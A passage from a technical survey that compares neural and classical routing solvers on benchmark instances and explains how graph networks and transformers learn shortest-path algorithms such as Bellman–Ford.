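Like ICAM, RRNCO uses a bias in its encoder to adjust how strongly one city influences another, but RRNCO learns this bias from the driving distance, driving time and compass direction between the two cities. The bias from A to B can therefore differ from the bias from B to A.

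The table gives gaps on road distances, relative to LKH-3 for the TSP and to PyVRP, a solver based on hybrid genetic search, for the CVRP. OR-Tools, Google's general-purpose optimisation library, ran for 20 seconds per instance. MatNet is an earlier network that takes a distance table as input.

| Method | TSP, training cities | TSP, new cities | TSP, clustered | CVRP, training cities | CVRP, clustered |
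|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRNCO | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| MatNet | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| OR-Tools | 3.4% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| POMO | 34% | 30% | 147% | 23% | 52% |
| LEHD | 46% | 41% | 129% | 34% | 78% |

RRNCO solved each TSP test set of 1,280 instances in 23 seconds, while LKH-3 took 1.6 hours on one processor core. With time windows added, RRNCO's gap was 3.7%, compared with 1.4% for OR-Tools.

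The figures for POMO and LEHD exaggerate how much performance is lost by using coordinates alone. Son and colleagues retrained MatNet, but not POMO or LEHD, on the road data, so those two were also tested on unfamiliar layouts. The difference between the clustered tests and the others suggests that layout accounts for a good part of the gap.

RRNCO's extra inputs matter less than the road data. On the time-window problem, removing driving times from the learned bias raised the gap from 3.74% to 3.93%, and removing directions as well raised it to 4.06%.

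### Wider data or a better network

These studies allow a rough comparison of what each kind of change achieved. The layout row averages the CVRP gaps across the uniform data and the eleven kinds of shift in Yi and colleagues' benchmark.

| Shift | Starting network | Neither change | Wider or more realistic data | Changed network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | LEHD-style | 10.8% | 2.4% | – | 1.9% |
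| Mostly layout | POMO | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% | – |
| TSPLIB, held-out instances | LEHD | 5.5% | 2.2% | – | – |
| Road distances, TSP | MatNet | 110.7% | 4.0% | – | 1.8% |

In the MatNet row, the starting network was trained on artificial distance tables and did worse on real roads than POMO, which used only coordinates. Training the same network on real distances removed almost all of the gap, and switching to RRNCO's architecture halved what was left. RRNCO also needed realistic data. Its gap was 7.7% when it was trained on distances made asymmetric by random noise.

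Training on wider data helped more than changing the network for vehicle capacity and real roads, but changing the network helped more for layout. In the layout comparison, the starting network had a fault in its normalisation, and wider data partly compensated for it. On clustered TSP instances the order reverses, with gaps of 1.1% for AMDKD-POMO, 2.1% for MixRoute and 3.9% for POMO. No study tested all four combinations of original or changed network with original or wider data, so none shows how much changing the network alone would help for capacity or roads.

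Wider training data can also help only with the cases it covers. Luo, Wu and colleagues trained on capacities from 10 to 500 and tested on seven values in that range, so their 1.9% result is little evidence of performance outside it. The road experiment is a stricter test because the network had not trained on the twenty new cities. Its TSP gap there was only half a percentage point larger than in the training cities.

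## The 2026 benchmark on 338 library instances

The studies of single shifts used different test instances, reference solutions and amounts of search, so their published gaps cannot be used to rank solvers. In February 2026, Ba and colleagues ran 17 neural solvers, without retraining, on one fixed set of 338 instances from public benchmark libraries. All 17 did worse than the best classical solver at every instance size, and several did worse than nearest neighbour or random insertion.

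### Instances and rules

Of the 228 TSP instances, 98 are chip designs, 81 come from TSPLIB, 27 are maps of individual countries and 22 are computer-generated clusters from an earlier solver competition. The largest have 100,000 cities. The 110 CVRP instances come from CVRPLIB. Ten are Belgian delivery problems with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, and the other 100, known as Set X, have 100 to 1,000.

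Not all library instances come from real-world routing problems. *Routing Arena* (Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues, 2023) lists Set X as synthetic. Its designers used a random generator and varied five properties: the number of customers, their placement, the position of the depot, the type of demand and the average route length. Set X is therefore much more varied than the usual training data.

For each neural solver, Ba and colleagues tested every released model trained on uniformly placed points and reported the one that solved the most instances, using the average gap to break ties. Decoding was greedy, without beam search, augmentation or fine-tuning on the test instance. They switched off hand-written local search such as 2-opt, with a few marked exceptions. Solvers that improve a finished solution ran for the largest number of rounds in their original settings (1,000 for DRHG). An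 instance counted as unsolved if the gap exceeded 100%, the 24-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory or the run took more than ten hours.

Solvers with several released models gain a small advantage when the model is chosen by its results on the test instances. SIL, for example, has five TSP networks, trained on instances of 1,000 to 100,000 cities, with average gaps from 9.8% to 12.3%.

The classical solvers had a time limit of a third of a second per node, or about 17 minutes for 3,000 nodes and more than nine hours for 100,000. Their gaps are averages over ten runs.

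### Results for the TSP

The table gives average gaps by number of cities. LEHD rebuilds its embeddings at every step, L2R uses a small network to shortlist 20 nearby cities before each choice, and DRHG repeatedly removes and rebuilds a region of a finished tour.

| Solver | Under 1,000 (69 instances) | 1,000 to 9,999 (109) | 10,000 and over (50) | All | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 228 |
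| Random insertion | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 14.1% | 228 |
| LEHD, greedy | 4.9% | 20.1% | 49.4% | 16.2% | 186 |
| L2R | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 228 |
| DRHG, 1,000 rounds | 0.10% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 228 |
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 228 |

Below 1,000 cities, LEHD's gap to the best known tours is less than half that of random insertion. Between 1,000 and 10,000 cities, random insertion does better. Above 10,000 cities, LEHD's gap is about twice that of nearest neighbour, and LEHD solved only 11 of the 50 instances. L2R's gap stays below 10% in all three groups. Among solvers that build a single solution from scratch, only L2R solved all 338 instances.

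Ba and colleagues also ran the conventional test on uniformly distributed cities, using the configuration each solver's developers had reported. The next table compares results on the two tests for solvers that build a tour city by city and for the two simple rules.

| Solver | Uniform, 1,000 cities | Library, 1,000 to 9,999 cities |
|---|---|---|
| ICAM | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| BQ-NCO | 2.3% | 19.0% |
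| LEHD, greedy | 3.1% | 20.1% |
| L2R | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| INViT | 5.2% | 12.1% |
| Random insertion | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.0% | 26.7% |

On uniformly distributed cities, all five networks beat both simple rules. On the library instances, the three networks that did best on uniform cities fall behind random insertion, while L2R and INViT, previously the weakest, come out ahead. Both choose only among nearby cities and rescale the neighbourhood to a standard size, so an unfamiliar map changes their input less.

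The columns differ in more than layout. The library instances are larger on average, and LEHD's gap on uniform maps reached 15.5% at 5,000 cities in the tests by Zhou, Wang and Lin. ICAM and INViT also ran without the augmentation they had in the uniform test. But the two simple rules perform about the same in both columns, so the library instances are not much harder in themselves.

The diffusion solver GenSCO also did much worse on the library instances. Its gap was 0.03% on 1,000 uniform cities with 2-opt and a network trained for that size, but 35.5% on the middle group of library instances without 2-opt and with one network for all instances.

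### Results for vehicle routing

On the CVRP, the strongest greedy network is ReLD, which keeps the light decoder but feeds it the current position and the distances directly.

| Solver | Under 1,000 (99 instances) | 1,000 to 9,999 (5) | 10,000 and over (6) | All | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 21.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 20.4% | 110 |
| LEHD, greedy | 11.3% | 19.2% | 32.8% | 12.0% | 105 |
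| L2R | 8.2% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 110 |
| ReLD | 4.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 107 |
| DRHG, 1,000 rounds | 11.1% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 11.7% | 110 |
| SIL, 1,000 rounds | 21.4% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 20.0% | 110 |
| HGS | 0.29% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 0.85% | 110 |
| AILS-II | 0.57% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.68% | 110 |

Nearest neighbour does better on larger instances in this benchmark, and on the largest it is about as good as L2R and ReLD. This may be partly because trips between the depot and the customers make up more of the total distance. If the number of customers per route stays the same, the length of these trips grows in proportion to the number of customers, while travel between neighbouring customers grows only with the square root of that number. A poor order of visits then adds a smaller share to the total. Route lengths vary in the libraries, so this can't be the whole explanation.

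DRHG is the best neural solver on the TSP, but on the CVRP it does worse after 1,000 rounds than ReLD does with one greedy pass. Contrary to the usual pattern, SIL has its largest gap on the smallest instances. Its reported network trained on instances with 50,000 customers, but training size cannot be the only cause, since the version trained on 1,000 customers did no better on the small instances (a 23.7% gap). The wide range of route lengths in Set X probably contributes, since changing the vehicle capacity strongly affects networks trained at one capacity.

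### Averages over different instances

Ba and colleagues averaged each solver's gap over the instances it solved, so two averages in the same column may cover different instances. For example, BQ-NCO has an overall TSP gap of 14.0% and LEHD has 16.2%, but BQ-NCO solved 164 instances and LEHD solved 186. Most of the extra ones are large instances, on which both solvers do badly. If LEHD's average gap in each size group were weighted by the number of instances BQ-NCO solved in that group, LEHD's overall gap would be 14.5%, so most of the difference comes from which instances each solver finished.

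*Fast T2T*'s diffusion solver found solutions for only 45 of the 228 instances, all with fewer than 1,000 cities. Its overall gap of 10.5% is lower than random insertion's 14.1%, but almost the same as random insertion's 10.6% gap in that size group.

The overall column also depends on how many instances each group contains. The CVRP set has 99 instances below 1,000 nodes and only 11 above, so ReLD's 4.6% mostly reflects its performance on Set X. AILS-II has a better overall score than HGS, although HGS does better on the instances below 1,000 nodes, which make up 90% of the set.

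The gap can grow with instance size even within a single size group. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) introduces a network for many kinds of routing problem, trained on instances with 100 customers. On Set X its average gap was 3.7% for instances with fewer than 251 customers, 5.7% for medium ones and 8.2% for the largest. The testing conditions differed from those of Ba and colleagues, so its overall average of 5.9% is not directly comparable with ReLD's 4.1%.

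### What greedy decoding leaves out

Greedy decoding makes the comparison more even, but it also removes steps that some solvers were designed to use, such as eightfold augmentation in ReLD and ICAM.

The effect of removing local search is clearest for GFACS, which combines a neural network with ant colony optimisation. The network supplies the initial preferences for edges. GFACS then samples many solutions per round, and edges from good solutions become more likely in the next round. Ba and colleagues tested the original version, which applies local search to the samples, and a version that skips local search in the last round and returns the best sample from that round.

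| Version of GFACS | TSP gap | TSP solved | CVRP gap | CVRP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With local search | 2.4% | 152 of 228 | 2.8% | 103 of 110 |
| Without local search in the last round | 45.4% | 88 of 228 | 36.8% | 102 of 110 |

On the CVRP, the original version is the best neural solver in the benchmark, but only because a conventional search repairs its solutions. On instances with fewer than 1,000 nodes, it took about 400 seconds each, a thousand times as long as ReLD, while HGS reached a much smaller gap in 111 seconds.

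Under these rules, the benchmark measures how well a trained network makes decisions on unfamiliar instances. Someone using a solver daily would leave every useful component switched on, and the solvers could then rank differently. Results obtained under other rules cannot be added directly to the tables. For instance, ResizeCO appeared after the benchmark, and Davidovitch and colleagues tested it with local search, on selected groups of library instances and with models chosen for each group.

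### Running times

On TSP instances with 10,000 or more cities, L2R took 153 seconds on average, while LKH-3 needed 14,600 seconds (about four hours) to find its best tour. L2R is about 95 times as fast, but its gap is 8.5%, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3. Random insertion took nine seconds and had a gap of 16.4%, so L2R roughly halves the excess length in 17 times the computing time. The time ratios are rough because the neural solvers ran on a graphics card and LKH-3 on an ordinary processor.

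LKH-3 may not need four hours to beat L2R, since its time limit was generous and Ba and colleagues did not test shorter ones. In tests by Davidovitch and colleagues on uniform maps of 10,000 cities, LKH-3's shortest run took about 21 seconds per map and ended 0.085% above the reference. At least at that size, LKH-3 would probably beat L2R within L2R's running time. On instances below 1,000 cities, LKH-3 matched the best known tours in eight seconds on average, while DRHG took 770 seconds for a gap of 0.10%.

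Speed is a better argument for neural solvers on the CVRP. Below 1,000 nodes, ReLD took 0.4 seconds per instance and HGS took 111 seconds. A fair comparison again needs short runs of the classical solver, which Davidovitch and colleagues report for uniform instances. At 1,000 customers, HGS had a gap of 2.4% after 2.4 minutes for the whole test set. ReLD with augmentation was 3.6 times as fast, taking 40 seconds, but had a gap of 3.4%.

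In 2023, Thyssens and colleagues had raised the problem of how to measure solving time. Most papers reported the total time for thousands of instances, which favours networks because a graphics card solves many instances at once, while the classical solver works through them one by one. The total also doesn't show when a search found its final solution. On one uniform instance of 100 customers, HGS found a strong solution within milliseconds, though its full run would have lasted far longer.

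They proposed to score the whole course of a run and to adjust time limits for hardware. If a machine has the speed rating s and the reference machine the rating s₀, a limit of T seconds becomes

T · s₀ / s,

so a machine with twice the reference rating gets half the time. Ba and colleagues report time per instance, which removes the advantage of batching, but they give only one time and one gap for each solver and size group.

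### The dispute over baselines

Several earlier papers, including those on SIL and GenSCO, reported that a neural solver had beaten the best classical ones. Ba and colleagues say their own results differ because the earlier comparisons used weak classical solvers or ran good ones with unfavourable settings.

The six largest CVRP instances show how a weak baseline can mislead. SIL with 1,000 rounds of re-construction has a gap of 7.4% in 71 minutes, while HGS has a gap of 7.9% in 115 minutes. A paper that compared SIL only with HGS could correctly report that SIL was better and faster. AILS-II, however, has a gap of 1.6% in 94 minutes. Its developers published it for large instances, but papers on neural solvers rarely include it. Zhou, Wang and Lin found that L2R beat HGS on uniform instances with 100,000 customers, but on these six L2R's gap is 11.1%, larger than HGS's.

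LKH-3 is a strong baseline for the TSP but a questionable one for the CVRP. When Davidovitch and colleagues compared solvers at short running times, they left LKH-3 out of their CVRP results because its gap stayed above 7% at 500 and 1,000 customers. Comparing neural solvers with such short LKH-3 runs on the CVRP makes the neural solvers look better than they are.

LKH-3's default setting is unfavourable on large TSP instances. Before exchanging edges, LKH-3 adjusts a penalty for every city, and by default the first phase of this adjustment grows in proportion to the number of cities. At 100,000 cities, it takes up much of a limited time budget. Ba and colleagues fixed the length of this phase at 1,000 steps, and on the largest group LKH-3's gap fell from 0.08% to 0.05% while its time fell from 4.1 to 3 hours. LKH-3 was already far ahead of every neural solver in this benchmark with the default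 setting, so the change matters mainly for comparisons with tighter time limits.

Ba and colleagues prefer to judge the network itself by comparing solvers of the same type. A network that appends one city at a time should be compared with nearest neighbour, because the two differ only in how they choose the next city. By this standard, LEHD does well on the TSP up to 10,000 cities. But for anyone who needs a tour, random insertion is the better choice in the middle size group, because it has a smaller gap and takes 0.05 seconds instead of 68.

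### Narrow training data or a basic limit

Every neural model in the benchmark trained on uniformly placed points. Ba and colleagues think the poor library results probably come from overfitting to this narrow data rather than from a fundamental limit of neural solvers. They add that the search procedures around the networks are simpler than those in the best classical solvers. They cite ReLD, ICAM and L2R as evidence that the networks learn something useful. All three receive distances as an extra input and beat nearest neighbour overall on the library instances, so their decisions must draw on more than distance.

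The benchmark cannot test this explanation because nobody retrained the models on other data, but smaller experiments support it. Askari and colleagues trained LEHD and POMO on clustered maps and compared them with the standard versions at 100 cities. Training on clustered maps cut LEHD's gap on clustered test maps from 1.5% to 0.45%, and POMO's from 7.0% to 2.6%. On uniform maps, it raised LEHD's gap from 0.57% to 0.85% and POMO's from 0.85% to 3.2%. Each model's design stayed the same, so the training data caused the changes. LEHD, which has the heavy decoder, did better than POMO on the layout missing from its training data, where its gap grew less.

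Training on larger instances does not solve the problem if the layout stays uniform. SIL's network for 100,000 cities had a greedy gap of 11.1% on the largest library group, while its network for 10,000 cities had a greedy gap of 4.1% on uniform maps of that size.

*Neural Cluster First, Route Second* (2026) shows more precisely where performance is lost. Its solver picks one seed point per vehicle, assigns customers to seeds according to a cost, and uses LKH-3 to order the visits. Marshall Fisher and Ramchandran Jaikumar proposed this scheme in 1981 with hand-written rules for the seeds and the costs. The new version learns both from instances of 100 customers, and the experiments replace one learned part at a time with the old rule. The gaps below are relative to HGS, with vehicle capacity fixed at 50.

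| Seeds | Assignment costs | 100 customers | 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Learned | Learned | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned | Classical | 4.3% | 2.8% |

At the training size, the fully learned version is best. At 1,000 customers, it loses nearly all its advantage over the classical scheme, and combining learned seeds with classical costs works better than either. The suggested explanation is that the training loss for the assignments encourages the network to memorise patterns typical of 100-customer instances.

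Narrow training data can explain why a network does worse on library instances than on uniform ones, but not why it trails the classical solvers, because it also trails them on layouts like those it was trained on. On 1,000 uniform cities, the greedy networks in the conventional test produced tours 1.6% to 5.2% longer than LKH-3's. Luo, Luo and colleagues reduced that gap to 0.58% with a 144-million-parameter network, still on uniform maps. No one has yet tested a network of that size on the 228 library instances.

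## Graph networks that learn the Bellman–Ford step

Researchers can check a network's shortest-path decisions against an exact rule, which they can't do for tours. A network that had learned the Bellman–Ford update step would keep working on graphs much larger than those it trained on.

### Bellman–Ford by hand

The algorithm stores a distance d(v) for every node v. It starts with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. In each round, every node recomputes its distance from the values of the previous round:

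d(v) ← min over u of d(u) + w(u, v),

where w(u, v) is the weight of the edge from u to v. Here u runs over v's neighbours and v itself, with w(v, v) = 0, so a node can keep its old value.

The earlier example graph has edges S–T (weight 10), S–A (2), A–T (7), A–B (3) and B–T (1), with S as the source.

| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | ∞ | 10 |
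| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In round 3, T's distance becomes 6, the minimum of its current 9, 0 + 10 through S, 2 + 7 through A and 5 + 1 through B. A fourth round changes nothing. After k rounds, d(v) is the length of the shortest path to v that uses at most k edges. T's shortest path, S–A–B–T, has three edges, so T needs three rounds. A graph with n nodes never needs more than n − 1 rounds.

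### The same step as a network layer

A message-passing graph network also updates every node from its neighbours. A layer that aggregates by minimum computes

h(v) ← U( min over u of M(h(u), w(u, v)) ),

where h(v) is the node's embedding, and M and U are small learned networks.

| | Bellman–Ford | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at node v | distance d(v) | embedding h(v) |
| Start | 0 at the source, ∞ elsewhere | 0 at the source, a large number elsewhere |
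| Candidate from u | d(u) + w(u, v) | M(h(u), w(u, v)) |
| Choice | minimum | minimum |
| New value | the minimum itself | U(minimum) |

The two columns are identical if the embedding is a single number, M adds its two inputs, and U returns its input unchanged, so the network needs to learn only the addition. The large number just has to exceed the sum of all edge weights (23 here) so that it can't be confused with a distance.

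Some networks aggregate by maximum instead, which works equally well because a network can negate the candidates, take the maximum and negate the result (*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, 2023). For T in round 3, this gives −max(−9, −10, −9, −6) = 6.

A layer that aggregates by sum would add the four candidates to get 34, but that sum doesn't determine the minimum, 6. To approximate the minimum, M and U would have to be nonlinear. For example, M could turn each candidate x into e^(−x), and U could take minus the logarithm of the total. This gives 5.89, close to 6, but only if the network reproduces exponentials and logarithms accurately over the whole range of distances.

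### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned this kind of match into a definition. Suppose a network consists of n learned modules, and that putting the functions f₁, …, fₙ in their places makes the network carry out a given algorithm. The network aligns well with the algorithm if

n × (number of examples needed to learn the hardest fᵢ)

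is small. A graph network's modules only need to learn one update of Bellman–Ford, whereas a plain feedforward network that receives the whole graph at once has to learn the entire loop. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers the number of training examples needed, under the simplifying assumption that the modules train one after another on correct intermediate answers.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a game that amounts to a shortest-path problem with unknown costs, on which Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds. Graph networks reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. Xu and colleagues explain the small difference by a faster variant of the algorithm. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, but raised that of Deep Sets, a network that processes every object separately and adds up the results,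 by 0.2%.

These graph networks aggregated by sum. They still did well because the test examples resembled the training examples, and a network can learn a curved function over the range its training data covers. Alignment in this sense therefore concerns how much data a network needs, and is a poor guide to how well it performs on graphs unlike those in training.

Graph networks align with dynamic programming, which builds each answer from the answers to smaller problems. The Held–Karp algorithm for the TSP is also a dynamic program, but its table grows exponentially with the number of cities, while a graph network has only one embedding per city. This may explain why routing is harder for graph networks than finding shortest paths. They also failed on another NP-hard problem, finding a subset of numbers that sums to zero. A network that Xu and colleagues designed to enumerate all subsets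 reached 98% accuracy, but its computation doubles with every added number.

### Why the minimum has to be built in

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how feedforward networks with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, behave outside the training range. Along any straight line away from the origin, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, so the network's output becomes a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that for very wide two-layer networks, the deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments, the outputs of trained networks were nearly straight just outside the training data, where more than 96% of linear fits had an R² above 0.99.

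Suppose a network learns x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues in a straight line with the slope it has at the edge, which is 2. At x = 5 it gives 9, but the correct value is 25. If the target is linear, the straight continuation is correct, provided the training data cover all directions.

This explains the difference between the two aggregations. With a built-in minimum, M has to learn d(u) + w(u, v), which is linear and extrapolates. With a sum, M and U have to learn nonlinear functions, which become inaccurate as soon as distances or neighbourhoods leave the training range. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that sums transferred worst to larger TSP instances.

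Xu and colleagues proved their claim about graph networks only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, and supported it for shortest paths with experiments. They trained three-layer networks on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with weights up to 10. Networks with minimum aggregation extrapolated well, while those with sums did not. Errors were largest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs, probably because such graphs allow degenerate solutions. A graph that is a single path, for example, has only one route between any two nodes.

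### Tests on graphs up to 75 times larger

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained networks to imitate Bellman–Ford step by step. The training set had 700 graphs of 20 nodes from seven families, including trees, grids and random graphs. At every step, the network predicted each node's current distance, whether the search had reached it, and its predecessor, which is the neighbour just before it on its shortest path. The table gives the share of predecessors that were correct after the last step.

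| Aggregation | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| Attention | 60.4% | 49.7% | 44.9% |

The mean is less than four points behind the maximum at the training size but 36 points behind at 50 nodes, so the test at the training size showed little of this gap.

Even with the right operation built in, the maximum network's accuracy fell to 76.5% at 500 nodes, 72.7% at 1,000 and 67.7% at 1,500. These figures overstate how often it finds a correct path, because every predecessor along the path must be right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 88.8% per node would give a correct five-edge path only 55% of the time.

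A network trained only on the final predecessors got 78.8% of them right on 100-node graphs, ten points fewer than one trained step by step. Training on larger graphs also helped, and a network trained on 100-node graphs reached 96.3% on 1,000-node graphs. Among the 100-node graphs, trees were easiest (97.8%) and grids much harder (83.8%). Veličković and colleagues suggest that on a grid decisions travel over long distances, so an early mistake spoils many later decisions.

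### When a small loss guarantees the right rule

The network of Veličković and colleagues stores 32 numbers per node, while Bellman–Ford needs only one, and many settings of the network's weights may fit 20-node graphs about equally well. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for training conditions that only a network implementing Bellman–Ford can fit.

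Their smallest example has five parameters, a, b, c, p and q:

h(v) ← ReLU( p · min over u of ReLU(a·h(u) + b·w(u, v) + c) + q ).

This is exactly one Bellman–Ford step whenever pa = 1, pb = 1 and pc + q = 0. Eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to force these conditions. On a single edge of weight x, the far node receives pb·x + pc + q. If this equals x for two different weights, then pb = 1 and pc + q = 0. On a two-edge path whose middle node already has distance x and whose second edge has weight 0, the last node receives pa·x + pc + q, so a correct answer forces pa = 1. Nerem and colleagues also proved that if the error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight graphs, then on any graph the output of one step is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct distance, plus or minus ε.

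A larger network has many more ways to fit a few paths, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = mean absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters).

Consider a network with L layers whose modules have m layers each, trained to carry out K steps. The proof shows that mL + mK + K non-zero parameters are enough to run Bellman–Ford exactly, and that a network with fewer cannot fit the training graphs. For two steps, two layers and two-layer modules, the number is ten. Now take any network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, with ε smaller than η. A single surplus parameter would add η to the loss, so the network cannot have one. What remains simplifies to

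h(v) ← μ_k · min over u of (h(u) + ν_k · w(u, v)),

with two numbers per step, and the training graphs force those numbers close to values that reproduce Bellman–Ford. On every graph, of any size, each K-step distance is then correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem also requires η to be below 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)).

The guarantee holds only if the loss is nearly minimal, and the theorem does not show that training gets there. Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly, because a count of parameters has no useful gradient, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values in their experiments. They trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman–Ford and tested it on 200 graphs of up to 200 nodes, including cycles and complete graphs. The average relative error was 0.006 with this penalty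 and 0.288 without it.

They also tested larger random graphs with about five edges per node, running the network either once or three times in a row.

| Nodes | 2 steps, no penalty | 2 steps, penalty | 6 steps, no penalty | 6 steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.36% | 6.2% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.35% | 9.5% | 0.41% |

Graph size has little effect on the error of a single run, even without the penalty. The number of edges per node stays the same, so a larger graph has more neighbourhoods, but they are similar to those in a smaller graph. But over three repeated runs, the error grows three- to fivefold in the network without the penalty, while it stays below half a percent in the network with it.

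*MINAR* (2026) describes a method for finding the part of a network that performs its computation. In a two-layer minimum network, the method recovered the minimal Bellman–Ford circuit. Surprisingly, the circuit's parameters generalised later in training than the full network did.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou, Nerem and colleagues (2026) replaced the count with a weighted sum of absolute values that gradient descent can use directly, and reduced the training set to K + 1 paths. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below one half, every K-step distance x is correct to within ε(x + 1). In their experiments, the test error was about 0.003 on graphs of both 64 and 1,024 nodes. An ordinary penalty on absolute values gave about 0.006, and one on squares gave between 0.013 and 0.037, with much less stable training. The smaller training set requires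 edge weights and a penalty strength that grow exponentially with K. The paper, too, leaves open whether gradient descent reliably reaches the required loss.

### Longer paths need more steps

In the four-node graph, a perfect two-layer network gives T a distance of 9, the same as two rounds of Bellman–Ford, but the correct distance is 6. The guarantee covers K-step distances. Nerem, Chen and colleagues state this explicitly in the abstract of the published version (2026), whereas the 2025 abstract referred to arbitrary shortest-path problems. A path of 300 edges needs 300 steps, so the network has to be run repeatedly, and each run starts from the previous run's output, including its errors.

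The simplified update shows how those errors build up. Suppose training leaves μ at 1.01 instead of 1, with ν equal to 1. A node k edges of length 1 from the source then gets a distance estimate of 1.01 + 1.01² + … + 1.01^k. This estimate is 10.6 instead of 10 after ten edges, and 172 instead of 100 after a hundred. If μ is below 1, the error keeps growing with every round, because the minimum always keeps the smaller value. With μ = 0.99, the estimate for a node at distance 2 drops to 1.98, then to 1.96, and after 100 rounds to 0.73.

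A network can also fit every training step and then fail abruptly. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, which ignores edge weights and finds the nodes reachable within each number of steps. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and 99% of them were at most five steps deep. They then tested 23 copies, trained from different random starts, on chains of up to 64 tightly connected clusters. Six marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them, although they had reproduced every step on all 6,000 training graphs. One was exact until step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17.

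The networks carry a hidden state from step to step, which Bellman–Ford does not need, and receive each node's number of edges as an input. In the dense clusters, that number was at the limit of the training range, and the hidden state drifted until the output flipped. Depth alone did not cause the failures, since all 23 copies solved mazes up to 403 steps deep. Resetting the hidden state every four steps repaired five of the six failing copies. Capping the edge count, leaving it out, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed every failure.

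Numerical precision sets another limit. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version of Bellman–Ford that stores every variable in a fixed number of bits, l, for graphs with a bounded number of edges per node. The graph can then have at most 2^l − 1 nodes, or 1,023 with ten bits, and no path can be longer than that.

### What the designer supplies

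The networks that extrapolate best have most of Bellman–Ford built in before training. The designer chooses the minimum as the aggregation function, sets the starting values, marks the source node, decides how many steps to run, and generates the training answers with the algorithm. When Wittig and colleagues left the source unmarked, the error rose from about 0.003 to between 0.82 and 0.99.

Nerem and colleagues see the learned step as a component for larger networks that compute paths as one part of a harder task. This is a reasonable use, and the game with unknown costs is a small example, because the network had to learn the costs as well as the paths.

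The method is harder to apply when nobody knows the right non-linear operation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their extrapolation paper that choosing it often takes expert knowledge or an extensive search over architectures. For the TSP, no one knows of an operation that would leave only linear steps to learn. The framework of Wittig and colleagues covers only polynomial-time algorithms, and they leave approximation algorithms for hard problems to future work.

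## Transformers on shortest paths and connectivity: an exact rule or a shortcut

The graph networks that worked on larger graphs had Bellman–Ford's minimum over neighbours built in. A transformer has no such operation, so it has to learn to follow edges with its attention layers. Several groups have trained small transformers on shortest paths, or on connectivity (whether any path exists between two nodes), and then examined which rule the networks learned.

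### Shortest paths from a map of the edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch on unweighted graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, where the shortest path is the one with the fewest edges. The network receives a list of edges, a source and a target, and writes out the path one node at a time. They trained it on about a million questions, shuffling the edges and relabelling the nodes so that it could not rely on fixed labels. Its accuracy was 99.42% on graphs that were not in the training data. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

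To find out how the network chose its paths, they compared its embeddings with the spectral embedding of the graph's edges, which is computed from the line graph. The line graph has one node for every edge of the original graph, and two nodes are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. Its normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(deg(i) · deg(j)) for neighbours i and j, and 0 elsewhere, where deg is a node's number of neighbours. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every original edge, and the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues assign similar numbers to edges that meet. The first few of these eigenvectors give each edge its coordinates in the spectral embedding.

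For example, the line graph of a six-node ring, 1–2–3–4–5–6–1, is also a six-node ring. The two eigenvectors of its Laplacian with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue place the edges in order, evenly spaced around a circle.

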